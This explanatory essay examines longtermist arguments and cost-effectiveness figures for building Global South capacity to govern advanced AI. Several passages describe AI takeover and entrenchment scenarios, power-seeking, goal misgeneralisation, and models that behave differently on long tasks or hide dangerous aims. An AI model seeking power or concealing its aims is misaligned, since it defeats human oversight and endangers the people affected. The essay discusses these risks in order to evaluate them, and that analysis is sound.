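# Longtermism and the capacity of Global South institutions to govern advanced AI

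## What longtermism, advanced AI and institutional capacity mean

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority today. Philosophers at Oxford coined the word around 2017, and many people who hold the view worry most about artificial intelligence (AI). Companies in the United States and China build most of the strongest AI systems. Other countries, most of them low- or middle-income, will use these systems, come to depend on them and sometimes be harmed by them. Their governments can shape what happens only as far as their institutions can do jobs such as finding out what a system does or making its owner obey a rule. People disagree about how much of this capacity exists, what keeps it from growing, and whether concern for the far future is a good reason to build it now. They disagree partly because they use a few terms differently.

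### Longtermism

The best-known case for longtermism comes from William MacAskill, a philosopher and leading figure in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he argues from three premises, quoted in Plant's (2023) review, *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*: future people count, there could be lots of them, and we can make their lives go better.

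MacAskill argues that future people count because the timing of a harm does not affect how bad it is. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a hiker drops a shard of glass on a path, and a child later cuts herself on it. The cut is just as bad whether it happens next week or in a century.

*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) estimates how many people could live in the future. In its most cautious scenario, humanity stays on Earth and lasts about a million years, which is within the normal range for a mammal species. At 10 billion lives per century, that gives 10¹⁴ future lives, roughly 12,000 times the number of people alive today. If digital minds spread across the Milky Way, the figure reaches 10⁴⁵. The paper uses expected numbers, which weight each possible future by its probability, so even a small chance of an enormous future counts heavily.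 A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number. A 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years, or 10¹⁸ lives in total, contributes 10¹⁶ expected lives, a hundred times the cautious figure.

The effects of most actions fade, so it is harder to say how anyone now could affect future lives. MacAskill scores an outcome by multiplying its significance (how good or bad it is on average), its persistence (how long it lasts) and its contingency (whether it would have happened anyway, and how soon). Few events score high on all three. Human extinction would score high on persistence because it is permanent. An existential risk is a risk of extinction, or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody can overthrow. Such a tyranny would be an extreme case of lock-in, where a state of affairs becomes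 very hard to reverse once established. MacAskill hypothesises that people can still shape civilisation now, but that it will soon become fixed in whatever form they leave it. He thinks the arrival of very capable AI may be one reason.

Moderate longtermism holds that the long-term future is *a* key priority, while strong longtermism holds that it is *the* key priority. Greaves and MacAskill define the strong form more exactly as the claim that, in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future and brings much larger benefits there than in the near future. They start the far future at some surprisingly distant date, say 100 years after the decision, and count the benefits a decision-maker could expect given the information available at the time. This claim is about which outcomes are better, and they also defend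 a parallel claim about what people ought to do.

Suppose a finance minister can spend a sum on anything she likes. If she is a moderate longtermist, she can include AI risk alongside malaria and schooling and debate how much each should get. If strong longtermism is true of her decision, she can find the best options by looking first at effects more than a century away. Critics doubt that people who may never exist have the same moral claim as the living, and that anyone can steer events so far off. The moderate view is easier to defend because it is a weaker claim.

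### Advanced AI in late 2026

Advanced AI means general-purpose AI at or near the limit of current capability, plus the more capable systems that its developers expect to build next. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software and answer a nurse's question about a dose. A program that only reads chest X-rays is not advanced AI in this sense, even if it reads them very well. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models of its time.

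Few organisations fit that description. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) credits the United States with 50 notable models in 2025, China with 30 and South Korea with 5. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each on the same chart, which covers only selected places. Companies produced more than 90% of the year's notable models, led by OpenAI (19), Google (12) and Alibaba (11). Epoch AI, a research group that combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The best score on the index rose 28 points in thirty-two months, from 126 in March 2023 (OpenAI's GPT-4) to 154 in November 2025 (Google's Gemini 3 Pro). Epoch AI's margin of error for the Gemini score runs from about 152 to 159, so the pace over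 any single year is uncertain, but the total gain is far larger than the error. The world's computing capacity for AI has more than tripled each year since 2022, by Stanford HAI's count.

How developers release their models matters a good deal to governments that did not build them. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, 45 reached users through an API, which lets customers send questions to the developer's servers and get answers back while the model stays with the company. Other developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own. One of these, a version of Qwen3 that Alibaba released in July 2025, scores 145 on Epoch AI's index, far above GPT-4. Both governments and criminals can get a strong model this way without asking permission. Cai and Guan (2026) point out in *The Differentiated Global South* that running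 one still takes specialised chips and skilled staff.

### The Global South

The Global South consists of the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. Common lists include more than 130 countries, though people disagree about borderline cases. Cai and Guan classify countries by their position in the AI economy and in rule-making rather than by income, so they include Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which are too rich to pass an income test. China is the largest disputed case. It often presents itself as a developing country, but it is also one of the two leading AI powers. Cai and Guan, who work at Fudan University in Shanghai, group it with the United States and the European Union as a source of the rules and technology that other countries must adapt to. China belongs outside the term when the question is how countries can govern AI that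 others build.

Some writers prefer the term "Global Majority". Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024), in *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, use it for people and communities with a history of exploitation or marginalisation, including those in Europe and North America. They reserve "Global South" for states and institutions, which is the sense relevant to government capacity.

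Cai and Guan's figures for four countries give an idea of the range.

| Country | Population online | Data centres | First national AI strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 65% | 296 | 2018 |
| Brazil | 84% | 214 | 2021 |
| Kenya | 35% | 19 | 2025 |
| Fiji | 75% | no figure | none listed |

India's cabinet approved a national AI programme in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years, and the programme has put more than 38,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, into service. Brazil has committed about 23 billion reais to its AI plan for 2024 to 2028, and its Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024. Much of Kenya's digital economy builds on the mobile-payment system M-Pesa, and the country has a strategy running to 2030, but it is short of computing power, capital and people trained to regulate. Cai and Guan place the Pacific island states, which include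 Fiji, among countries that have neither an AI industry nor regulatory specialists and that take their rules largely from templates written by the European Union, UNESCO (the UN's agency for education, science and culture) and regional organisations.

These countries cannot be ranked on a single scale. Fijians are more likely to be online than Indians, but India can train its own models, while Fiji has nobody to regulate models made by others. A finding about Kenya may not hold in Brazil, and findings about either country are of little use for understanding a small island.

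The data-centre column needs some caution. Cai and Guan draw on two sources for the United States, one giving 4,438 centres and the other over 5,400. If counts for the best-documented country can differ by about a thousand, the smaller counts are unlikely to be exact. The counts also don't distinguish a room of ordinary servers from a building full of AI chips.

### Institutional capacity

Institutional capacity is the ability of public bodies to carry out a task. A law or strategy can assign them the task without giving them that ability, and is much easier to produce. Cai and Guan warn that publishing an AI strategy does not amount to being able to govern AI. Readiness means having enough institutional capacity to act on advanced AI before it causes serious effects, or soon after. This definition is stricter than the one used in most published rankings of "AI readiness".

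Cai and Guan break capability down into infrastructure, research, capital, skilled people and institutions. Those are ingredients. An official who has to deal with a particular AI system needs to know what her government can do with them, and for that it helps to divide capacity into five tasks:

- Foresee risks. Someone in government works out, before a system arrives or changes, what it could do to hospitals, elections or the power supply.
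- Make and enforce rules. Parliament or a regulator sets requirements, and inspectors, courts and penalties make companies meet them, including companies with no assets in the country.
- Test systems. Public bodies, or laboratories they trust, run evaluations: structured tests of what an AI system can do, or of how it behaves under given conditions.
- Respond to incidents. Officials hear of a failure quickly, have the authority to suspend the system, and can keep essential services going without it.
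- Negotiate abroad. Diplomats and technical experts win terms from foreign governments, companies and standards bodies that domestic law cannot secure.

Weakness in one task undermines the others. A legal duty to test a model achieves little if nobody can run the test or interpret the result, and a negotiator with no record of what went wrong at home does not know what to ask for.

A country can have an AI strategy and still have none of the five. Suppose a health ministry buys an AI assistant for rural clinics from a foreign company. The assistant uses a frontier developer's model, through an API, to flag patients who probably have tuberculosis. The country's national AI strategy has a chapter on health and a commitment to safe and trustworthy systems.

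The setting on a tool like this determines how many healthy patients it wrongly flags and how many sick ones it misses, and reducing one error usually increases the other. Anthony and colleagues use the example of tuberculosis to argue that somebody has to decide which error is worse, and that this decision tends to fall to the developer. Suppose 10,000 people visit the clinics in a month and 100 of them have the disease. On a sensitive setting, the tool finds 95 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1,000 healthy people. On a stricter setting, it finds 70 and wrongly flags 200. A health service with plenty of laboratory tests would choose the sensitive setting. But if the laboratories can test only 300 flagged patients a month, the sensitive setting flags far more people than they can test, and the stricter one may lead to more confirmed cases. The company chose the sensitive setting with richer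 customers in mind, and nobody at the ministry knew there was a choice.

Nobody asked, either, what would happen if the developer replaced the model underneath the tool. The ministry signed the company's standard contract, though it might have held out for advance notice of model changes, perhaps together with neighbouring countries that use the same tool. It relied on the company's accuracy figures, which came from patients in another country, because it had no local records to test against and no staff to run the test. When the developer updates the model, the tool begins to miss cases, and months pass before anyone notices. Clinics have no channel for reporting AI failures, and no official has clear authority to switch the tool off. The data protection law might apply, but the regulator employs three lawyers and no engineers, and the company's local office handles only sales. Anthony and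 colleagues describe this last obstacle as common. Multinational companies tend to keep their policy and responsible-AI teams at headquarters, often in the United States, so people with a complaint reach regional staff whose jobs have little to do with it.

Governments with modest means can correct some faulty AI tools themselves. Tanzania's government wanted AI tools to help it decide which roads to repair, but existing algorithms, trained on smooth roads in the United States and Europe, worked poorly in a country where more than 95% of roads are partly paved dirt. According to Anthony and colleagues, the government then worked with researchers to label local training data by hand and train a new algorithm from scratch. That remedy suits a narrow tool for grading roads, but a health ministry cannot train a frontier model from scratch. If it finds a fault in one, its options are to refuse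 the product, negotiate the contract, regulate the seller or join other governments in pressing the developer.

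## Should poorer countries give priority to long-term AI risk?

A government that hires engineers to test AI systems, or sends lawyers to negotiate over them, has less money left for clinics and schools. Farhad, writing about how Global South countries can improve their capacity to govern AI, asks whether these countries are "passengers in flight" who passively adopt technology and rules from elsewhere. He also asks how much priority AI governance deserves given their many other urgent problems. Most people would set that priority by comparing the harm AI might do in the next few years with the harm that malaria or dirty water does now. Longtermists also count the effects on everyone who might live later, which can change the answer.

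### The longtermist argument

In the philosophy dissertation *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) argues that humanity may survive for millions, billions or even trillions of years, and that if so, the expected value of the future is astronomically great. Some things people could do now would shift the course of that future by more than a ridiculously small amount, and Beckstead thinks that making it one millionth better, in expectation, is enough. Beckstead concludes that what matters most, from a global perspective, is doing what is best for the path that humanity's descendants take over all that time.

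A long future isn't automatically a valuable one, so Beckstead adds four assumptions:

- Additionality: a period of history in which people live good lives makes that period better than one in which nothing of value happens.
- Period Independence: by and large, each period adds to or subtracts from the value of history by an amount that does not depend on how other periods go.
- Temporal Impartiality: the value of a period does not depend on when it occurs.
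- Risk Neutrality: an uncertain prospect is worth its expected value.

People reject each of these conditions. Beckstead accepts in *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, an outline of the same project, that if conditions like these are relaxed significantly, the far future matters much less and priorities such as health in the developing world become more pressing. He claims only that the thesis could well be true and that most thoughtful people give it too little credence.

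Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, argues for a similar priority in *The Precipice* (2020). One of his reasons is that people alive today benefit from the work and sacrifices of earlier generations. They can't repay the dead, but they can do the same for future generations. He suggests that humanity start by spending more on protecting its future than it spends on ice cream.

Greaves and MacAskill's benchmark for doing good in the near future is handing out bednets in malarial regions, which in 2020 saved a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They compare this with the expected number of lives that $100 would save if spent on reducing one of three large risks. That number depends on their estimate of how many people will live in the future.

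| Use of $100 | 10²⁴ future people (main estimate) | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ (most cautious) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

In the last column, spending on asteroids or pandemics does worse than spending on bednets, as Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge. Spending on AI does 4,000 times better, but its figures have the least evidence behind them. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe over the coming century, well below the 1% to 10% that experts tended to give. They also assume that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent 1% of those catastrophes. Together, these assumptions imply that the spending would cut existential risk by 0.001%, or one in 100,000. They say there is no hard quantitative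 evidence for this.

Longtermists describe two ways in which AI could ruin the future. In a takeover, systems far more capable than people seize power to pursue their own aims. In an entrenchment, an authoritarian government builds such systems first, uses them to dominate the world, and passes control to machines that share its ideology and never die. In either case the future population may be enormous, and the concern is how well it would live.

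Some philosophers hold that creating a happy person does not make the world better, because nobody would have been worse off if that person had never existed. On that view, preventing extinction does little for people who would otherwise never have existed, but preventing a permanent tyranny still helps those who would live under it. The argument for preventing tyranny is therefore harder to reject than the argument for preventing extinction. Wilkinson argues in *How to neglect the long term* that the stakes are potentially astronomical simply because vast numbers of people are likely to live in the future, whatever anyone does now.

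Other critics object to adding up well-being at all. Suppose 10 billion people each have a welfare of 1, and someone can either raise them all to 2 or create a huge number of new people at 1.5. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, favours creating the new people if there are enough of them. Average utilitarianism favours helping the existing people, however many new ones there could be. But *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) shows that the two views agree more closely if the average also covers a very large background population that the choice doesn't affect, such as everyone who has already lived, and perhaps animals too. Adding n people of welfare w to a background of Z individuals with average welfare a changes the average by n(w − a)/(Z + n). When Z is much larger than n, this is close to n(w − a)/Z, so doubling the number of new people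 roughly doubles the effect. Average utilitarians may therefore also have reason to care about how many people live in the future.

### What a $10 million programme would have to achieve

These are arguments for reducing AI risk in general. A programme that trains regulators in a country without any frontier developer might reduce it very little. To see how small a reduction would justify the programme, suppose it needs $10 million that could otherwise fund health aid, which saves a life for every $5,000. The health aid would save 2,000 lives, so the programme would have to do at least as much good.

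The programme matches that if the cut in extinction risk, multiplied by the number of lives at stake, is 2,000. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, it must cut the risk by 2.5 in 10 million. If 100 trillion future people count, which is Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious figure, a cut of 2 in 100 billion is enough.

At their rate of one in 100,000 for each $1 billion, spending $10 million reduces the risk by one in 10 million. That is 5,000 times the reduction the programme needs if future people count, but the programme would need a reduction 2.5 times as large if only people alive today count. Its advantage over health aid therefore comes almost entirely from benefits to people who do not yet exist.

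Greaves and MacAskill's rate is for money spent directly on making AI safer. The programme works less directly, because it has to change national policy, the policy has to change how companies develop AI, and that change has to lower the risk. Suppose the programme has a 1 in 5 chance of changing national policy, and the new policy then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of affecting AI development. If both happen, extinction risk falls by 1 in 10,000. Multiplying these gives an expected reduction in extinction risk of 2 in 100 million. With 100 trillion future people, that is an expected 2 million lives saved, a thousand times as many as the health aid would save. Counting only people alive today, it is 160.

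Suppose instead that the chance of affecting AI development is 1 in a million. The programme then does only as well as the health aid, even counting all those future people. If the final cut in risk is also 1 in a million rather than 1 in 10,000, the programme is worth 20 lives and the health aid is a hundred times better. Nobody can measure whether a small state's rules have one chance in a thousand or one in a million of changing what a company in California builds, and it is hard to know whether such states can influence developers at all.

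The policy might also backfire, perhaps by driving a company to a country with weaker rules. If a harmful effect is nine-tenths as likely as an equally large helpful one, only a tenth of the expected benefit is left.

Even where the expected value calculation favours the programme, some people will refuse to base the decision on such tiny probabilities. Greaves and MacAskill call this the problem of fanaticism. They imagine choosing between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but whoever takes it will almost certainly let a thousand people die for nothing. They think this is one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail, but that the alternatives may be worse. Any consistent theory that rules out such gambles must at some point also rule out accepting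 a very slightly lower chance of winning in exchange for an arbitrarily larger prize.

They also reply that the probabilities aren't so tiny when a whole society acts. A one-in-100,000 chance of preventing catastrophe is larger than the one-in-a-million risk of dying on a 500-mile drive, and it isn't fanatical to wear a seat belt on that drive. This reply works for a billion dollars of well-aimed spending, but not for a programme that only just breaks even, with a 2-in-100-billion chance of preventing catastrophe. That chance is about a fiftieth of the reduction in the risk of dying from wearing a seat belt for one mile.

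### A philanthropist and a finance minister

A philanthropist can spend the $10 million on anything, anywhere. Greaves and MacAskill imagine one called Shivani and argue that her donation does roughly its proportional share of what a billion dollars would do. If she accepts their figures, she should compare the programme with research on AI safety rather than with health aid, because the research does thousands of times more good than health aid. In the example above, the research cuts risk by 10 in 100 million and the programme by 2 in 100 million, so she should fund the research. To choose the programme instead, she would need some reason to think that capacity in poorer countries is unusually neglected or unusually influential.

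A finance minister chooses between funding the programme and funding her own country's clinics. She has little reason to consider a research group in Berkeley, and she spends money that belongs to her citizens. If she has 50 million citizens and counts only their lives, the programme must cut extinction risk by 4 in 100,000 to match 2,000 lives saved. That is 160 times the cut needed if everyone alive counted. The benefits of a safer world go mostly to foreigners, so every government has some reason to leave the cost to others.

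A policymaker in a poor country also has different duties. Greaves and MacAskill argue that people ought to put the far future first because one should choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, no serious moral prohibition stands in the way and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor. They say this sacrifice is arguably minor "at least for most members of rich countries". In a country where many people lack clean water, the sacrifice would fall on people who have very little to give up. Beckstead asks only how good it would be to shape the far future, and sets aside justice, special obligations and how much the present generation should sacrifice. So someone could accept nearly everything in both texts and still deny that a poor country's government must spend its health budget on extinction risk.

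The minister does have some advantages over Shivani. She can change a procurement contract, draft a law or instruct a diplomat, often for much less than $10 million. She also has reasons to act that don't depend on people in the distant future. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda et al., 2024) warns of several ways AI could harm her citizens within their lifetimes. Those reasons are probably enough to justify some spending on capacity, but a longtermist has to show that more spending is justified.

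### How much to discount the future

Finance ministries usually give less weight to benefits that arrive later. The standard formula for how much less is the Ramsey rule:

discount rate = pure time preference + η × growth

Pure time preference is how much less a benefit counts simply because it comes later. Growth is the yearly rise in consumption per person. The number η (eta) describes how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When η is 1.5, an extra dollar is worth about a third as much to someone with twice the income.

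If pure time preference is zero and η is 1.5, growth of 4% a year gives a discount rate of 6%, and growth of 1% gives 1.5%. A hundred units of consumption in 50 years are then worth about 5 today in the fast-growing country and about 48 in the slow-growing one. The gap comes entirely from how much richer people in each country will be. At 4% growth, people in 50 years will consume about seven times as much as people do now, so it makes little sense to take money from today's poor to make those future people even richer.

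This reasoning is about consumption and doesn't apply straightforwardly to lives. A girl who dies in 50 years loses as much whether or not her neighbours have become rich, so growth is no reason to give her death less weight. The reasoning applies even less well to human survival, because the formula assumes that richer people will exist to consume.

Pure time preference is different because it would also reduce the value of future lives. Discounting at 1% a year cuts the most cautious estimate of future lives from 10¹⁴ to about 10¹⁰, close to the number of people alive today. The $10 million programme would then need to cut extinction risk by 2 in 10 million, about as much as if future people were not counted at all. Greaves and MacAskill concede that their argument fails with even a modest positive rate.

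Greaves and MacAskill defend a zero rate of pure time preference on the ground that almost all moral philosophers accept it, though only 38% of economists agreed in a survey of those who study discounting. Some philosophers think it is permissible to care more about nearer generations, as it is to care more about closer relatives. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that this would justify a discount large enough to defeat their argument.

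A minister can have a good reason to discount the programme even if she values future lives as much as present ones. The next government might close it, or the technology might change so much that the training becomes useless. These are doubts about whether the programme will work, so they belong in the chain of probabilities. If she also raises the discount rate to allow for them, she counts them twice.

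### A Nigerian case for building institutions now

In 2025 a community organiser in Nigeria who works on AI safety argued for spending of this kind in an entry to an essay competition on longtermism. The philosophers Jacob Barrett and Andreas Schmidt had asked what political institutions could safeguard the long-term future, and the organiser replied that those institutions must not be confined to wealthy democracies. Weak institutions leave a society more exposed to disinformation and authoritarian surveillance. By 2050 Africa's population should be close to 2.5 billion, more than a quarter of the world's, so a good future for humanity depends heavily on what happens there.

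The organiser makes three proposals. Governments and funders should train policymakers in AI governance through education and fellowships. Regional organisations such as the African Union, ECOWAS (the West African bloc) and ASEAN (the Southeast Asian one) should build long-term thinking into their work, for example with advisory councils on technological risk. International bodies that set AI rules should give the countries where most of the world's people live a real part in the decisions.

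The organiser anticipates the objection that regional organisations already have more crises than they can handle. The organiser replies that adapting to a changing climate or securing a food supply also requires planning beyond the next election or grant, and argues that officials who learn to think further ahead will therefore deal better with present problems too.

One reader objected that a framework that puts the future first could do harm in places with poverty, unemployment, food insecurity and fragile infrastructure. The organiser agreed that nobody can talk about safeguarding the year 2500 while failing to feed people in 2025, but argued that stronger institutions help with both.

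Training officials to govern AI can sometimes save lives in the near term too. Suppose that officials trained by the $10 million programme discover that a diagnostic tool is missing sick patients, and that fixing it saves 1,500 lives over a decade. The programme then has to save only another 500 to match the 2,000 saved by the health aid. For a minister who counts only her country's 50 million citizens, the necessary cut in extinction risk falls from 4 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000. If the fix saved 2,000 lives, the programme would match the health aid without the long-term argument.

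But 1,500 is an invented number, and the essay contains no estimate to replace it. Greaves and MacAskill warn of a "surprising and suspicious convergence" when someone claims that the best way to help people now is also the best way to help the far future. They are thinking of bednets, but the warning applies equally to the organiser's claim. Neither a fellowship that teaches officials about extinction from AI nor a unit that checks clinical software necessarily serves both goals. Programmes that do both probably exist, but funders will have to find them case by case.

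Farhad gives a more modest answer that is easier to act on. Countries should assess their situation, try a targeted policy, evaluate it and learn from it over a long period, instead of searching for the most comprehensive regulation they can pass today. Greaves and MacAskill would have some sympathy with this, since they suggest that anyone who doubts the available ways of helping the far future can pay for research into better ones, or save the money until a good opportunity arises. A government could learn from a small programme what a larger one would be worth, without taking much from the health budget.

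The blogger vmasrani (2020), in *Against longtermism*, objects to longtermism as a whole, reading an earlier version of Greaves and MacAskill's paper as advice to ignore the consequences of an action for the first 100 to 1,000 years. In the later version, they write that near-future benefits can be large in absolute terms, and claim only that the available far-future benefits are many times larger. This answers part of the objection, but in practice a decision-maker who accepts strong longtermism would still begin by asking about the far future, and a sick child's treatment would rarely affect her choice. Greaves and MacAskill also argue that a young graduate would do more good in expectation as an AI safety researcher than as a development economist. In a country with few trained people, losing such graduates to AI safety would weaken the ministry of health.

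### Should the money go where the laboratories are?

The organiser also considers the longtermist objection that if money for reducing AI risk is scarce, perhaps it should go to places with leading AI laboratories, such as Silicon Valley, London and Shenzhen. The organiser grants that the laboratories would matter most if a badly misaligned AI emerged tomorrow. But AI may change societies gradually instead, and then who benefits and who governs matters a great deal.

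One reader of *The AI governance gaps in developing countries*, an article about AI-driven exploitation in low- and middle-income countries, had doubted that work in those countries would achieve much. The article reminded the reader that these countries are still part of the system, and that a weakness in one part can compromise the whole.

The bucket comparison holds for some risks and not others. If criminals can download an open-weight model and use it from any country where the police won't notice, weak policing in one country endangers all the others. But if the risk comes from a laboratory's decision about how to train its next model, a better regulator in Dhaka does nothing to stop it. The comparison is therefore a good argument for building the ability to detect and respond to misuse, but it doesn't support the idea that training officials will change how companies design AI.

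The answer also depends on what an extra dollar achieves. Greaves and MacAskill expect diminishing returns, because sensible funders pay for the best opportunities first. When they wrote, they called AI safety extremely neglected and could name only one major foundation that focused on it, spending under $30 million a year. By 2026, the philosopher David Thorstad could list government institutes in Britain and the United States, AI companies, other grantmakers and several university centres among those working on existential risk from AI. If money spent near the laboratories now achieves less than it did, spending elsewhere looks better by comparison, but nobody has published the figures for capacity programmes that would show how much better.

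### Doubts about the size of the risk

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) questions whether AI is likely to disempower humanity. Many people with this worry argue that power is useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals will seek it. Thorstad thinks they move too quickly from what would help an agent to what it will do. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone predicting catastrophe has to show that many intelligent agents would probably seek so much power that humanity would permanently lose control if they succeeded.

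Thorstad finds no good argument for this much stronger claim. Researchers have trained systems that learned the wrong goal. In a game that rewarded opening chests with keys, one system learned to pursue the keys themselves, and wherever keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. But that system was simple and its mistake was harmless, and a model trained on a large part of human writing can explain why the mistake is silly. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

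The GPT-4o test is weak evidence about what a more capable system would do. A model can give the right answer in conversation but act differently when it has a long task and the means to carry it out, and Thorstad himself notes that a system with dangerous aims would gain nothing by announcing them. He also argues only that the leading arguments fail to establish the danger, which doesn't show that the danger is small.

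Suppose his doubts persuade someone to cut Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.001%. On their cautious estimate of future people, $100 spent on AI safety would then save one life in expectation instead of 100, which is still 40 times better than bednets. The same hundredfold cut would leave the capacity programme only ten times better than health aid, down from a thousand times better in the first version of the example. A little more pessimism about changing national policy or influencing companies would eliminate that remaining advantage.

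Thorstad argues against the fear that AI systems will seize power for themselves. A minister can accept his argument and still want a capable regulator because she worries about a president using AI against opponents, or about faulty software in hospitals.

### Doubts about predicting the far future

Greaves and MacAskill point out that longtermists in the Middle Ages might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, without realizing that supporting science would do far more good. People today may be missing something just as important. Greaves and MacAskill answer that a decision-maker can act only on the information available, and that the possibility of better options nobody has thought of doesn't make the known ones worse. They also say it would be overly pessimistic to insist that work on AI safety is as likely to backfire as to succeed.

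That seems fair for research into making AI do what people intend, but less clearly so for building state capacity. Officials who learn to detect disinformation can also learn to track journalists, and a ministry with its own computing centre can use it to watch the opposition. Entrenched dictatorship is one of the two AI disasters that Greaves and MacAskill want to prevent, and helping an authoritarian government use AI better could make it more likely, at least in that country. A longtermist should therefore care which institutions get stronger. Funding courts, independent regulators or universities is less risky in this respect than funding a security ministry, though not free of risk.

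### Does longtermism favour rich countries?

In a much-criticised passage of his dissertation, Beckstead considers the ripple effects of saving a life, meaning its indirect effects on other people and later generations. Richer countries have more innovation and their workers are more economically productive, so saving a life there may have larger ripple effects. He therefore finds it more plausible that "saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, "other things being equal".

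Émile Torres, a philosopher who once supported longtermism and is now one of its best-known critics, has quoted the passage as evidence that the view favours people in rich countries over people in poor ones. Defenders point to the words "other things being equal". Saving a life usually costs far more in a rich country. If it costs $5 million there and $5,000 in a poor country, the ripple effects of saving the life in the rich country would have to be a thousand times larger to make up the difference. Beckstead also writes that nobody knows how far the ripples of ordinary actions extend, or how positive they are.

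The defence works as practical advice, since a donor who reads the whole passage still has good reason to buy bednets. But it doesn't reject the idea that someone's life may be more worth saving because she is more productive, and many people object to that idea whatever bednets cost. The idea also relies on an unreliable forecast of who will be most productive. An observer in 1200 would have had good reason to expect more from the engineers of the Islamic world than from those of northern Europe.

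A funder could make the same mistake with AI by assuming that only countries with advanced technology will shape the future. But elsewhere in his dissertation, Beckstead points out that some early choices are hard to undo. The American constitution, for example, still governs policy because later generations have found it difficult to change. He also lists improving political systems among the promising ways to shape the future when nobody can predict the details. Countries now deciding who may inspect or switch off an AI system could live with those decisions for a long time.

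Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp make a different criticism in *Democratising Risk* (2021), arguing that a small and unrepresentative group of scholars has had too much say over which risks to humanity matter and what to do about them. This criticism is especially strong when a foreign foundation pays a poor country's ministry to work on extinction risk, because the citizens never voted for the foundation and might have preferred to see the money spent on clinics. Longtermists can answer that future people have no vote either. That is a reason to give them some representation, but it does not entitle a foundation to speak for them. A funder who takes the criticism seriously would let the country's own institutions set the programme's aims, even if they chose something less useful to the far future.

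### Duties to ancestors and descendants

African philosophers have reasons to care about the long term that do not depend on Greaves and MacAskill's arithmetic. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu described a moral outlook in which the living owe duties to their ancestors, and one of the most pressing is to keep the land in good condition for later generations. He suggested that people with this outlook would be puzzled by Western debates about whether the unborn have rights.

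Kevin Behrens, a South African philosopher, develops two ideas of this kind in *Moral Obligations towards Future Generations in African Thought* (2012). The first is that the natural environment belongs to a community that includes the dead and the unborn, so nobody alive may use it up. The second is that people who are grateful to their ancestors for preserving the environment should show it by preserving the environment in turn. Ord's argument about repaying the past is similar.

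Thaddeus Metz, who has spent much of his career in South Africa, argues in *Toward an African Moral Theory* (2007) that right actions promote a harmony in which people share a way of life and care about one another's good. His version does not require belief in ancestors. One can extend it to descendants by asking whether people today are leaving them a society in which such relationships are still possible.

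These accounts are modern reconstructions, and no single one represents a continent with thousands of communities. Wiredu and Behrens were writing mainly about land and the environment, so counting a trustworthy court or a competent regulator as part of the inheritance extends their arguments, though not by much.

The main disagreement with longtermism is over whether the future matters more when it contains more people. For Greaves and MacAskill, a future with a thousand times as many people is potentially a thousand times as important. Gratitude to one's ancestors and the duty to care for shared land do not grow with population in this way. Someone who cares about the future for these reasons would care little whether the galaxy could support 10³⁶ lives, but could still think extinction a terrible wrong because it would end a line that many generations had worked to continue.

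A minister would also find it hard to separate the future from the present, because the living belong to the same community as their ancestors and descendants. She could not honour that community by letting children go without medicine to cut the risk of extinction by 2 in 100 billion, or by spending everything on the present and leaving the next generation with AI systems that nobody in the country could control.

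## How advanced AI could harm countries that do not build it

In 2011, when Myanmar reopened after decades of isolation under military rule, less than 1% of its people had internet access. By 2020, about 44% did. Abungu and colleagues use the country to show how fast a technology from abroad can change a society that had no part in designing it. Many people gained information and new ways to earn money, but others used online platforms to spread hate speech, which made ethnic violence worse.

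Their paper, published in December 2024 by the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes six ways AI could do similar or greater damage in the Global South, all of which would harm people alive today. It concerns "highly capable AI", which they expected within five to ten years and defined as systems that would outperform people at many kinds of paid work and pursue long-term goals with little supervision.

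In its *Preliminary Report* (2026), the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI finds that the Global South is disproportionately exposed to AI's security risks, partly because it relies on foreign software, has limited means of withstanding or containing harm, and is short of local data, which makes AI systems work less well there. The panel also warns that most evidence on AI's effects comes from high-income, English-speaking settings. There are therefore good reasons to expect more harm in poorer countries, but few measurements of how much.

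### Lost work and lost revenue

Abungu and colleagues take much of their economic argument from Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, economists who wrote about AI and developing countries in 2021. Many poorer countries have grown by selling goods and services that take a lot of labour, because their labour is cheap. If software can do the same work for less, a company in Chicago may automate the work at home instead of using a call centre in Manila. Companies are likely to automate office work first, and factory work could follow if AI makes robots good enough.

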